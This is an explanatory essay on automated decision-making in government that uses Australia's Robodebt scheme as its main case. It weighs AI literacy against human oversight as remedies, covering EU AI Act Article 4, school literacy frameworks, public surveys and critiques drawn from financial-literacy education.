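# AI literacy and human oversight as responses to automated decision-making

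## Automated decisions and the two proposed remedies

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to shape those decisions with a score, a flag or a recommendation. Welfare agencies use it to assess claims and look for fraud, courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and banks, employers and hospitals use it to sort applicants and patients. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts systems that run on pre-programmed rules.

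When automated decisions go wrong, two remedies often come up: AI literacy, which teaches people how the systems work, and human oversight, which keeps a person responsible for each decision.

### From data to action

An agency first gathers data about a person, such as the income a benefit claimant declared and the income an employer reported to the tax office. Software then applies a rule or a model to the data. A rule is an instruction that somebody wrote in advance, such as "reduce the benefit once earnings pass a set limit". A model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, a technique known as machine learning. Given thousands of old claims, some fraudulent and some honest, the computer works out which features were associated with fraud. The result is often a score, such as an estimated 73% chance of fraud. A threshold turns the score into a category (everything above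 70% gets a flag), and the category triggers an action, such as stopping the payment, sending a letter or passing the file to an investigator.

Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. The data may be out of date or describe the wrong person, and a hand-written rule may misstate the law. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) notes that algorithms learned from data behave less predictably than programmed ones and tend to reproduce the biases in that data. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing how many innocent people to trouble for each guilty one, even though the threshold looks like a technical setting.

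The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* applies the term to systems that carry out the final action without anyone's approval, systems that give their output to an official who decides, and software that only guides an official through the facts and the law. This broad definition makes sense because officials who make the final decision may still defer to the software. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that when staff rely this heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

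### False positives and false negatives

A system that looks for something, such as fraud or disease, can be wrong in two ways. It can flag a case it should not, such as an honest claim marked as fraud (a false positive), or fail to flag a case it should (a false negative).

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. It buys a tool that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

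| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 650 claims, of which 160, or about one in four, are fraudulent. It clears 95% of honest claimants, but the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the fraudulent claims it catches, because 5% of 9,800 is much more than 80% of 200. If fraud were five times as common, the same tool would flag 800 fraudulent and 450 honest claims, and nearly two flags in three would be right. People therefore need to know how common fraud is, as well as the tool's error rates, to judge how likely a flag is to be right.

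Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The tool classifies 94.7% of the claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time and catch no fraud. The agency cannot solve the problem by changing the threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 40 missed frauds but put more honest people under suspicion, and a higher one would do the reverse.

The harm done by the 490 false positives depends on what the agency does after a flag. An honest claimant loses an afternoon if an investigator calls to ask for a payslip, but may lose much more if the agency sends a bill. Australia moved from roughly the first approach to roughly the second.

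### Robodebt

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government pursued current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019 for money many of them did not owe. The government later set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, led by Catherine Holmes. She reported in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces her overview of what happened.

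Australian law ties most income support to what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office, however, held figures that employers had reported for a whole year or a loosely specified part of it. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers individually checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply details.

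Under Robodebt the department dropped most of that work. Its software prompted the recipient to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient did not reply, could not account for the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Wherever the average exceeded what the person could earn on full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

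A hypothetical recipient is out of work from July to December, truthfully reports no income and draws benefits for 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job at 2,000 dollars a fortnight, leaves the benefit and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars each, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she spent on benefits. She receives a bill although she owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady pay, and according to Austaxpolicy, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients into part-time and casual work.

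She could have corrected the record, but the department was asking for evidence from as long as five years back, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push recipients online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's numbers in the Tasmanian Times text, 99,404 people had debts that rested on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department was by then sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

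Counts of the people affected by Robodebt vary depending on what is counted. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000. About 381,000 people received refunds totalling 746 million Australian dollars.

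Holmes found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that then went to cabinet did not mention averaging. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after being caught up in the scheme, and Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths. The scheme also cost more than it saved. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists budgeted savings of 4.77 billion dollars, estimated actual savings of 406 million and costs of 971 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, which adds 475 million dollars in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, The New Daily (2026) reported.

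Robodebt did not require machine learning, and its central calculation was a division. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as "a system of business rules", which would work the same way until someone rewrote them. A law or training course that covered only machine learning would not have applied to Robodebt.

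Holmes also concluded that removing human intervention was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in Information Age. Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, went further in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, saying the key message was that there should have been a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each output before it takes effect. That seems right if the human was one of the old compliance officers, who would have rung the employer, but it is less clear that any human would have done so. In 2015 the department ran a version of the scheme with staff in place of the software, and they too relied on the employers' figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. The department later brought in large numbers of temporary workers to cope with enquiries, yet the Attorney-General's Department records that averaging was still used in between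 52% and 66% of debt calculations from 2017 to 2020. Human involvement does not make debts lawful if staff apply an unlawful rule. The old officers had the time and the legal powers to find out what somebody had really earned.

### What each remedy is for

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills that people need to use, judge and question AI systems, including knowledge of their rights. Its supporters want it for both the public and the staff who work with the systems. It is meant to prevent errors that come mostly from misunderstanding. As the EDPS observes, people may not know that software had any part in a decision about them, and so have no reason to question it as they might question a clerk. They may assume that a computed figure has been proven, and pay it. Officials may read a flag as a finding of guilt. Such misunderstandings were common in Robodebt, but the scheme also shows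 that literacy helps little when a notice leaves out the necessary information. The department's letters did not explain how it had calculated the debt, so even a recipient who knew all about income averaging could not easily tell that it had been used in her case.

Under human oversight, a reviewer checks a system's output and can accept or change it before it takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, traces the appeal of this arrangement to an old tension in public administration. Citizens want officials to treat everyone by the same rules, but also to notice when a case is unusual. Software is meant to provide the consistency, and the reviewer the attention to circumstances. The reviewer is expected to catch obvious errors, correct for bias against particular groups and allow for cases nobody foresaw when writing the rules.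 In its response to Holmes, the Australian Government spoke of putting humans "back at the centre of human services". Green thinks this faith in reviewers is misplaced, because most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do this job reliably.

Neither remedy works well without the other. If the reviewer of the 650 flagged claims knows that the tool clears 95% of honest claimants and concludes that a flag is 95% likely to be right, she will begin each file expecting fraud, and 490 honest people will have to convince her otherwise. If she knows that three flags in four are false, she will first look for an innocent explanation. She has the same authority in both cases. The EDPS adds that reviewers who feel unqualified to question a complicated system tend to defer to it. It recommends that systems show the confidence level of each output and how it was produced.

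AI literacy also depends on oversight, because an affected person who understands what went wrong still needs somebody with the power to correct it. Some Robodebt recipients worked out the error and appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Several tribunal members set the debts aside because an average cannot by itself prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Tasmanian Times text explains that this was easier because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn of them. The national ombudsman also investigated in 2017 and cleared the scheme, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation. The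 government gave way only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General had advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both remedies. It said that departments that automate decisions should disclose this on their websites in plain language, publish their rules so that independent experts can examine them, and give affected people a clear path to review. It also said the government should consider a body with the power to audit such systems. In April 2026, an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed. It described a current government assessment system in which a reviewer, even one at the tribunal, can only order a fresh assessment by the same software. If that account is accurate, a claimant can win a review and still get the same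 result.

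## What AI literacy means and who is expected to have it

People use "AI literacy" to mean three abilities that do not always go together. Tool skill means getting good results from an AI system, for instance by giving a chatbot clear instructions and checking its answers. Understanding means knowing how systems produce their outputs and how they go wrong, well enough, for example, to explain why most of the claims flagged as fraud in the earlier example of 10,000 were honest. Civic knowledge means knowing where organisations use such systems, who is responsible for the results and how to challenge them.

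Many people have tool skill without the other two. According to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, 68% of teenagers already use AI, but a pupil can do homework with a chatbot every evening and learn nothing about credit scores. She can also see the chatbot's output, compare it with other sources and discard it, which most people affected by automated decisions cannot do. Robodebt recipients, for example, received a demand for money with no explanation of how it was calculated.

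The main definitions of AI literacy differ a good deal in how much prompt-writing, statistics and administrative law they include, so a government that announces an AI literacy programme may be planning to teach any of these.

### Three definitions

Much of the later research builds on *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Drawing on earlier research, they list 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it.

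Most of the list is about understanding AI, such as telling whether a product uses it, knowing the steps of machine learning, and knowing that data need interpretation. The competency titled "decision-making" concerns how a computer arrives at an answer and has little to do with what happens to someone whose loan application fails. Decisions about people appear mainly in a single competency on ethics, alongside issues such as privacy and employment. Long and Magerko wrote for people who design courses and learning tools, and their list does not include knowing how to appeal a decision.

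The definition in the EU's AI Act covers more people. Article 3(56), which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* reproduces, refers to the skills, knowledge and understanding of "providers, deployers and affected persons". Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it, while deployers use it in their work. All three groups, taking into account their rights and obligations under the Act, should be able to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms.

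This definition is the only one of the three that names affected persons, but its wording fits them badly because a benefit claimant, for example, does not deploy anything. Only the awareness of risks and harms and the mention of rights apply to her. The mention of rights is the closest any of the definitions comes to civic knowledge.

The Act's definition also does not cover all automated decisions. Under Article 3(1), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The rule-based Robodebt software did not do this, so a person could probably be fully AI-literate under the Act without knowing anything about systems like it.

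The most detailed definition is for schools. On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs international school tests, launched the framework *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026). According to Rowe's (2026) blog post on the launch, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on a draft. The Commission's announcement defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. The framework divides this into 19 competences in four domains, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels and a classroom example.

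| Domain | Competences | What learners do | Closest it comes to decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Recognise AI, check its outputs, examine bias and environmental costs | Exploring why facial recognition works better for some groups than others, and what follows when it informs decisions |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI tools | Nothing |
| Manage AI | 4 | Decide which tasks to give to AI and monitor the results | Discussing when human judgement should override a self-driving car |
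| Shape AI | 4 | Examine, test and improve the design of systems | Comparing ways to select data when AI makes "decisions that affect others" |

At most five of the 19 competences relate to automated decisions, and most of the examples given for those five are about other subjects. The competence on predictive systems could have covered risk scores, but its examples are film recommendations, a music app and social media feeds. The competences refer to decisions that affect others only once, and in the accompanying exercise pupils sort animals into groups and discuss what happens when new animals fit none of them. A good teacher could easily connect this exercise to Robodebt, where workers with uneven pay did not fit the system's assumptions, but the framework does not make that connection. None of its competences mentions appeals or complaints.

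It improves on the AI Act in one way, by covering systems that follow hand-written rules. In another exercise, a pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and the class watches what the robot does with an item the criteria do not cover. This is a decent introduction to how a rule can be applied correctly and still give the wrong answer.

A bigger limitation is that the framework almost always treats the learner as somebody who uses AI. The learner decides whether to "accept, revise or reject" an output, and Rowe stresses that refusing to use AI at all can be a responsible choice. These are sensible things to teach future caseworkers, but a claimant cannot revise or reject her own risk score, and nobody asked her whether the agency should use one. She has to persuade somebody else to change the score, and that takes a different skill.

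In *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, Hendrick makes a more basic complaint about definitions that rest on "future-ready attitudes". He argues that teachers cannot plan a lesson around an attitude or assess one, and that nothing in such a definition is specific to AI. He is right about the one-sentence definition, but his complaint has less force against the individual competences, since a teacher can plan a lesson around the rubbish-sorting robot and check afterwards what the pupils understood.

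### Article 4 of the AI Act

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to every provider and deployer of an AI system, whether the system edits text or decides on loans. The article's original wording, reproduced in a SAIG guide, required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated the systems for them.

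In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have replaced this duty with encouragement in order to cut paperwork, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. A draft circulated in February 2026 by the Council of the EU, where the national governments negotiate, was similar. It would have required governments and the Commission to encourage employers to train their staff, but the employers themselves would have had no duty under Article 4.

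Estonia objected to the change in comments that appear in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), writing that AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness and relevant to all jobs. It suggested that governments and the Commission should support employers, especially small ones, rather than take over the obligation. Estonia answered the objection that a single rule could not suit everyone by saying that the support could differ from one employer to the next. Ireland did not take a side on the principle but asked for guidance on what the change would mean for governments and for the authorities that enforce the Act.

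The final text is closer to Estonia's position than to the Commission's. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers keep their own duty, and the Commission and national governments must help them meet it. The duty is weaker than before, though. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

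The regulation's preamble gives three reasons: stakeholders had reported that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation; data, which the preamble does not cite, indicated an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies; and AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The burden on small companies is a reasonable concern, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus had the same duty under Article 4 as a bank that scores borrowers. The appeal to strategic priorities is less convincing, because a strict duty exists for companies that do not already treat literacy as a priority, and those that do lose little from it.

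AI Campus's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the result as a welcome, pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus is a German learning platform that offers free courses to help organisations comply with the article.

Suppose a benefits agency shows its caseworkers a one-hour video about AI, and afterwards none of them can say how often the agency's fraud tool is wrong. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that their AI literacy was not sufficient, although the agency could have answered that it had done its best. The regulator's argument is harder to make under the new wording, because the agency has taken a measure and the law does not require it to achieve a particular result. A regulator could still object that the video was not tailored to the agency's circumstances, since Article 4 requires organisations to consider the context in which they use a system and the people on whom they use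 it.

Regulators do not seem inclined to ask for much more than that. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal regulator, advises organisations that they need no certificates, standardised courses or AI officer. It suggests a general introduction to data and AI, then training on the organisation's own systems, then courses for particular roles, but none of this is binding. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can breach an organisation's duty of care, particularly when someone is harmed as a result, and recommends keeping records of any training.

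Staff who work with systems the Act classes as high-risk should eventually get stronger guarantees. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that Article 26(2) still sets separate requirements for their training and competence. However, the same package of amendments that weakened Article 4 also postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as employment and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main provision on what such staff should know.

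Neither version of Article 4 requires anyone to teach the public AI literacy. The preamble to the 2026 regulation lists "other affected persons", such as claimants, among those who need the skills to make informed decisions about AI, and Article 3(56) includes them in the definition of AI literacy. But Article 4 mentions them only as people an organisation should consider when it trains its staff.

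### Schools and national programmes

Most people who learn about AI without an employer's help will probably do so at school. The Commission and the OECD let each country decide whether to adopt their framework, but the OECD will soon test students on part of it. PISA, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds, will include an assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029. Piacentini (2025), in *Shaping Future Success*, describes an hour of tasks followed by a short survey about the students' experience with AI. In one possible task, "flag the AI", students would look for media made or altered with AI and explain how they recognized it. Other tasks will test how well students judge the credibility and bias of digital content and how they use AI to create and collaborate.

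The assessment will not test how students think about training data and design decisions because, according to Piacentini, these are harder to capture in a large-scale test. Yet these parts of the school framework come closest to explaining why a risk score might treat someone unfairly. None of the tasks he describes involves a decision about a person. By the early 2030s, governments should have good figures on whether teenagers can spot a fake photograph, but they will probably know much less about whether those teenagers could question a refused loan. Since education ministries tend to watch PISA results closely, schools may also spend less time on what the test leaves out.

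What is available to adults varies widely by country. Finland has one of the best-known programmes, Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. They first aimed to reach 1% of the Finnish population, or about 55,000 people, and the course has since drawn more than a million sign-ups worldwide. That figure overstates what people learned, because many who start a free online course never finish it. The course leans towards understanding, and one chapter teaches Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier calculation that only about one fraud flag in four was right.

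Germany has put more effort into workplaces. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a network of about 100 AI instructors who support small and medium-sized companies with workshops, demonstrations and assessments of their readiness to use AI. The stated aim is to show these companies what AI could do for their business. AI Campus adds free online courses, including one on the AI Act, and runs a federally funded project to build AI skills at universities. A hundred instructors can visit only a small fraction of the country's companies, so most employees who learn anything will presumably learn it online or from their employer. None of these programmes is intended for people who want to know why, for example, the job centre stopped their payments.

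### A caseworker and a claimant

A caseworker at a benefits agency might be very good with chatbots. She uses one to summarise long files, checks the summaries against the originals and knows when to rewrite a prompt. But she has no idea how often the fraud risk score that the agency gives her for every claim is wrong.

She is partly literate by Long and Magerko's definition, because she can collaborate with AI and use it as a tool but cannot critically evaluate the system that matters most in her job. Under the school framework, she would do well in the domain on creating with AI, and she handles the chatbot's summaries as recommended, but she has no basis for accepting or rejecting the risk score. Her own literacy is no longer the test under the AI Act, and her agency may be able to satisfy Article 4 if it has given her some suitable training.

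She lacks only the rate of fraud and the tool's two error rates. A trainer could explain the arithmetic in an afternoon, but only if the agency or its supplier has measured those rates and will share them. Otherwise, no course can teach her the answer, and the best use of her AI literacy would be to ask why the rates are unavailable.

The claimant in this example has never used a chatbot and could not say what an algorithm is. She does know that she can appeal against a decision, that there is a deadline, and that an advice centre in town will help her with the form. She would meet almost none of the competences on Long and Magerko's list, and she would fall below the school framework's basic level in most of its competences. She would do slightly better under the AI Act's definition, because it mentions the rights of affected persons.

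Even so, she may be better protected than a neighbour who builds websites for a living but assumes that the agency's figure is final. In the Robodebt cases that reached the tribunal, its members explained the legal argument against averaging. A recipient could benefit from that argument without making it herself, but only if she got her case in front of someone who could make it.

Knowing how to appeal only helps her if she suspects that something is wrong. If she believes that computers do not make mistakes, she may pay a debt she does not owe instead of appealing. So she also needs to know that software may have produced the figure and that a precise figure can still be wrong. This is far less than any of the three definitions requires, and she does not need a course to learn it. The agency could tell her in the letter announcing the decision, next to the appeal deadline.

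## The civic argument for AI literacy and the objections to it

Supporters of public AI education usually hope for more than a claimant who knows that the figure in her letter may be wrong. Without basic AI literacy, argue Schiff and colleagues (2025) in *AI literacy*, people are poorly equipped to understand decisions about government services, lending and health care, and a handful of multinational companies may end up controlling important parts of society's future. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) adds that literate citizens can contribute more to policy debates and take part in audits of algorithms. Set out in steps, the argument is:

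1. People can contest, or vote on, only those automated decisions that they recognise.
2. Education can teach them to recognise such decisions.
3. People who recognise them will act, and institutions will respond.
4. Public education about AI is therefore a defence against bad automated decisions.

The opening premise is too strong. A Robodebt recipient who remembered what she had earned could dispute her debt without knowing that software had calculated it. But she had to know about the averaging to see that the same mistake had probably produced thousands of other debts. Voters need that kind of knowledge too, since a practice few people have heard of is unlikely to become an election issue.

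### How many people know

Some of the most detailed figures are for the UK, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with the Alan Turing Institute to ask 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 whether they had heard of eight uses of AI. Of those surveyed, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition by the police, but only 24% had heard of AI that estimates whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. Awareness of these assessment systems had not clearly risen since the previous survey in 2022/23.

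The number of people who know that such a system has assessed them must be lower still. The researchers did not ask about personal experience of the loan and benefit systems, because they expected people to find the question hard to answer.

Their data are now almost two years old, and awareness may have grown since. Two surveys published later in 2025 covered trust instead. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that Opinium polled more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. Of these, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% considered AI dangerous and did not want the public sector to use it at all.

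People do not seem to need much knowledge to form such views. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 59% were concerned about AI in benefit assessments, more than three times the share who had heard of it, so most of them apparently first learned of it from the questionnaire. The 90% who had heard of police facial recognition probably did not learn about it in a classroom, since it gets a lot of media coverage. Knowing about it did not turn them against it, as 91% of the public thought it beneficial. Overall, 39% were concerned about it, but the figure was 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents, who were also more worried about false accusations.

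That difference between groups is a problem for the voting half of the argument, because most voters will never be subject to the systems they vote on. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in benefit decisions than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients trusted it even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses. A well-informed majority could therefore vote in good faith for a system that the people subject to it distrust.

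### Secret, complex and soon replaced

Schools cannot teach pupils about systems that their owners keep secret, and many systems are too complicated for a lesson. Lund and Teel point out that even most of the experts who design large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fully know how they work (*AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, 2026). An agency may well also replace its software before the pupils are old enough to make a claim.

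The usual reply is that citizens need to know how these systems are used, how often they are wrong and what rights people have, more than they need to understand code. A patient can know what a drug is for and how often it has side effects without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, a claimant can know that the benefits office scores claims for fraud, that most of its flags are wrong and that she can appeal. This knowledge also stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular program, because a right of appeal still applies after the software is updated.

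This seems right for how automated tools are used and what rights people have. Error rates are harder to teach because they change with each version of a tool. A course can only teach people to ask for them, and somebody has to publish them. Education can therefore help people recognise automated decisions in general, but whether they can recognise a particular one depends on what the organisation discloses.

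Existing courses mostly teach careful use of AI. Lund and Teel compared four AI literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and jointly from the European Commission and the OECD. They found that all four present the learner as a careful user of AI's outputs, with no real part in governing the systems. This slightly understates the joint framework, which has a whole domain on shaping AI. Lund and Teel would add teaching about how governments regulate AI and how citizens can take part. Researchers have separately run experiments to test whether teaching of any kind improves people's judgement about AI.

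### Shifting the burden

If people learn to recognise automated decisions, institutions may expect them to protect themselves. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that this is happening with chatbots. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information, which leaves the checking to them. Companies that make AI companions warn users not to take the companion too seriously when, they argue, the companies should change the design. Maitra and colleagues also claim that talk of individual responsibility crowds out political remedies, because public debate can cover only so much. In *AGI isn't "coming" – it's already reshaping how young people think*, Belshaw similarly objects to the term "AI literacy" because it suggests a skill that each person lacks and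 draws attention away from the companies that design and fund the systems.

Most of these examples involve people who chose to use a chatbot. The objection is stronger for automated decisions, because the people affected did not choose to use the system. Under Robodebt, the department stopped making its own enquiries and told recipients to find old payslips, which shifted the burden onto them. If the government had run an AI literacy campaign beforehand, it could also have argued that recipients had been taught how to check.

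The burden would also be heaviest for disadvantaged people, who are least able to carry it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that they often know less about how institutions work, have fewer people they trust to guide them and suffer more when something goes wrong. Benefits agencies also assess these people more than anyone else.

Some supporters of AI literacy invite the objection. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development*, for instance, recommends governance that treats accountability as "mutual understanding rather than top-down enforcement". The paper also gives developers and policymakers duties, but an agency that has billed someone for a debt she does not owe should have to refund her, whether or not they understand each other.

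There is less evidence that AI literacy displaces regulation. In the Ada Lovelace survey, the share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022/23 to 72% in late 2024, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions. NatCen, whose panel supplied the respondents, reports that people across the political spectrum held this view about laws. Chatbots became familiar to most of the public over the same two years, so familiarity with AI and demand for regulation can rise together. However, the two surveys sampled slightly different populations, and using a chatbot is not the same as being AI literate. In the EU, the 2026 amendments both weakened the AI literacy duty and postponed the rules for high-risk AI, so literacy does not appear to be replacing regulation there.

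### The comparison with financial literacy

Lauren Willis, a law professor, made a fuller version of this objection against financial education. In the 2000s, American politicians of both parties supported teaching people about personal finance so that they could choose their own mortgages, pensions and insurance. *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (Willis, 2008) argued that this teaching was unlikely to work and would do harm.

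Her first reason was the gap between what people knew and what the products required. She later cited a survey in which more than 40% of Americans approaching retirement could not work out how to divide lottery winnings among five people. Products also changed faster than courses could, and people took out mortgages too rarely to keep up. Financial firms could spend far more than educators. When public campaigns warned about predatory lenders, lenders of every kind began to advertise themselves as trustworthy. Even people who knew the material often decided badly because they were stressed or too optimistic.

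Few people wanted the financial lessons they were offered. In *The Financial Education Fallacy* (2011), Willis describes a study in which credit card companies warned thousands of customers that they were at risk of falling behind and offered them a free online course. Only 0.4% tried to log on, and 0.03% finished.

Willis argued that financial education classes also did harm by making some people more confident without making them more competent. People who got into trouble were told they should have known better, and politicians could point to education instead of regulating the market. Even a provider of financial education, replying to her in *Financial Literacy Education Under Attack* (2008), agreed that she was right to worry about education replacing reform. Willis preferred free professional advice, sensible default options, bans on some products and rules on how sellers earn their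 money. She argued that people should not have to be their own financial advisers, since they do not act as their own doctors or lawyers.

Later research shows that Willis was too pessimistic about whether financial education can work at all. In a 2021 presentation, Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues cite a widely quoted 2014 analysis in which financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Their own paper, *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (2022), combined 76 randomised experiments covering more than 160,000 participants. On average, the programmes improved both knowledge and behaviour, by about as much as education does in other subjects. But an average improvement does not show that financial education can replace regulation, which was the claim Willis mainly opposed.

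Much of this carries over to automated decisions. The gap in knowledge is at least as wide, since the agency has the software and its test results while the claimant has only a letter. The systems change, and courses could give people false confidence here too. If a claimant had been taught about AI, a government could easily blame them for not spotting an error.

The comparison fails in other respects. A good course might lead a borrower to a better mortgage, but it cannot help a claimant pick different software, because the agency chooses it. However, the claimant only has to suspect that a figure is wrong and find out where to take it, which requires much less knowledge than comparing mortgages.

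A borrower who learns to choose well also helps mainly herself, but an agency's software applies the same rule to everyone, so one successful challenge can help thousands of people. A course completed by 0.03% of the roughly 440,000 people affected by Robodebt would have reached about 130 of them. That would be far too few for mortgage education, but the Australian government gave up income averaging after only two recipients had gone to the Federal Court. A court case takes lawyers and money as well as understanding, though, and the earlier tribunal victories helped almost nobody else.

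Financial education was supposed to help people cope with a lightly regulated market, whereas civic education about AI could teach them to demand regulation, which is roughly what Willis wanted instead of courses. Whether it does depends on what the courses contain, and so partly on who pays for them.

### Companies that sell AI and pay for AI education

Willis was struck by how much financial firms spent on financial education, even though customers who manage their money well are usually less profitable. Some firms used the courses for marketing. Others paid for programmes whose content they did not control. Willis concluded that these firms feared being regulated if they could not point to education as the solution.

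Companies that sell AI now pay for a good deal of AI education in the United States. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) and Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI* give the sums.

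| Company | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AFT academy | $12.5 million over five years |
| OpenAI | AFT academy | $8 million, plus $2 million in technical resources |
| Anthropic | AFT academy | $500,000 |
| Microsoft | Online training by the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union | $325,000 |
| Microsoft | AI training, research and free AI tools for education, including the AFT grant | $4 billion |
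| Google | AI education and job training, including free access to its own tools | $1 billion |

The academy hopes to train 400,000 teachers in five years, with funding of less than 60 dollars per teacher. The billions in the last two rows include the value of the companies' own products that they give away.

In *An Uncomfortable Union*, Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney compare the agreement to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction. They believe that nobody can use AI ethically, but the concern about a conflict of interest does not depend on that belief. A company that sells chatbots has an obvious reason to favour lessons on how to use them over lessons on when to refuse them.

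The sponsors and the unions reply that teachers are in charge. OpenAI says teachers must lead the conversation about how to use AI. According to Castanet, both unions insisted that educators design and lead the training, that it include tools from several companies and that the unions own the material. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said she had approached the companies and that nobody else was offering to help. Her last point is hard to dismiss, because teachers without training will still encounter AI in their classrooms.

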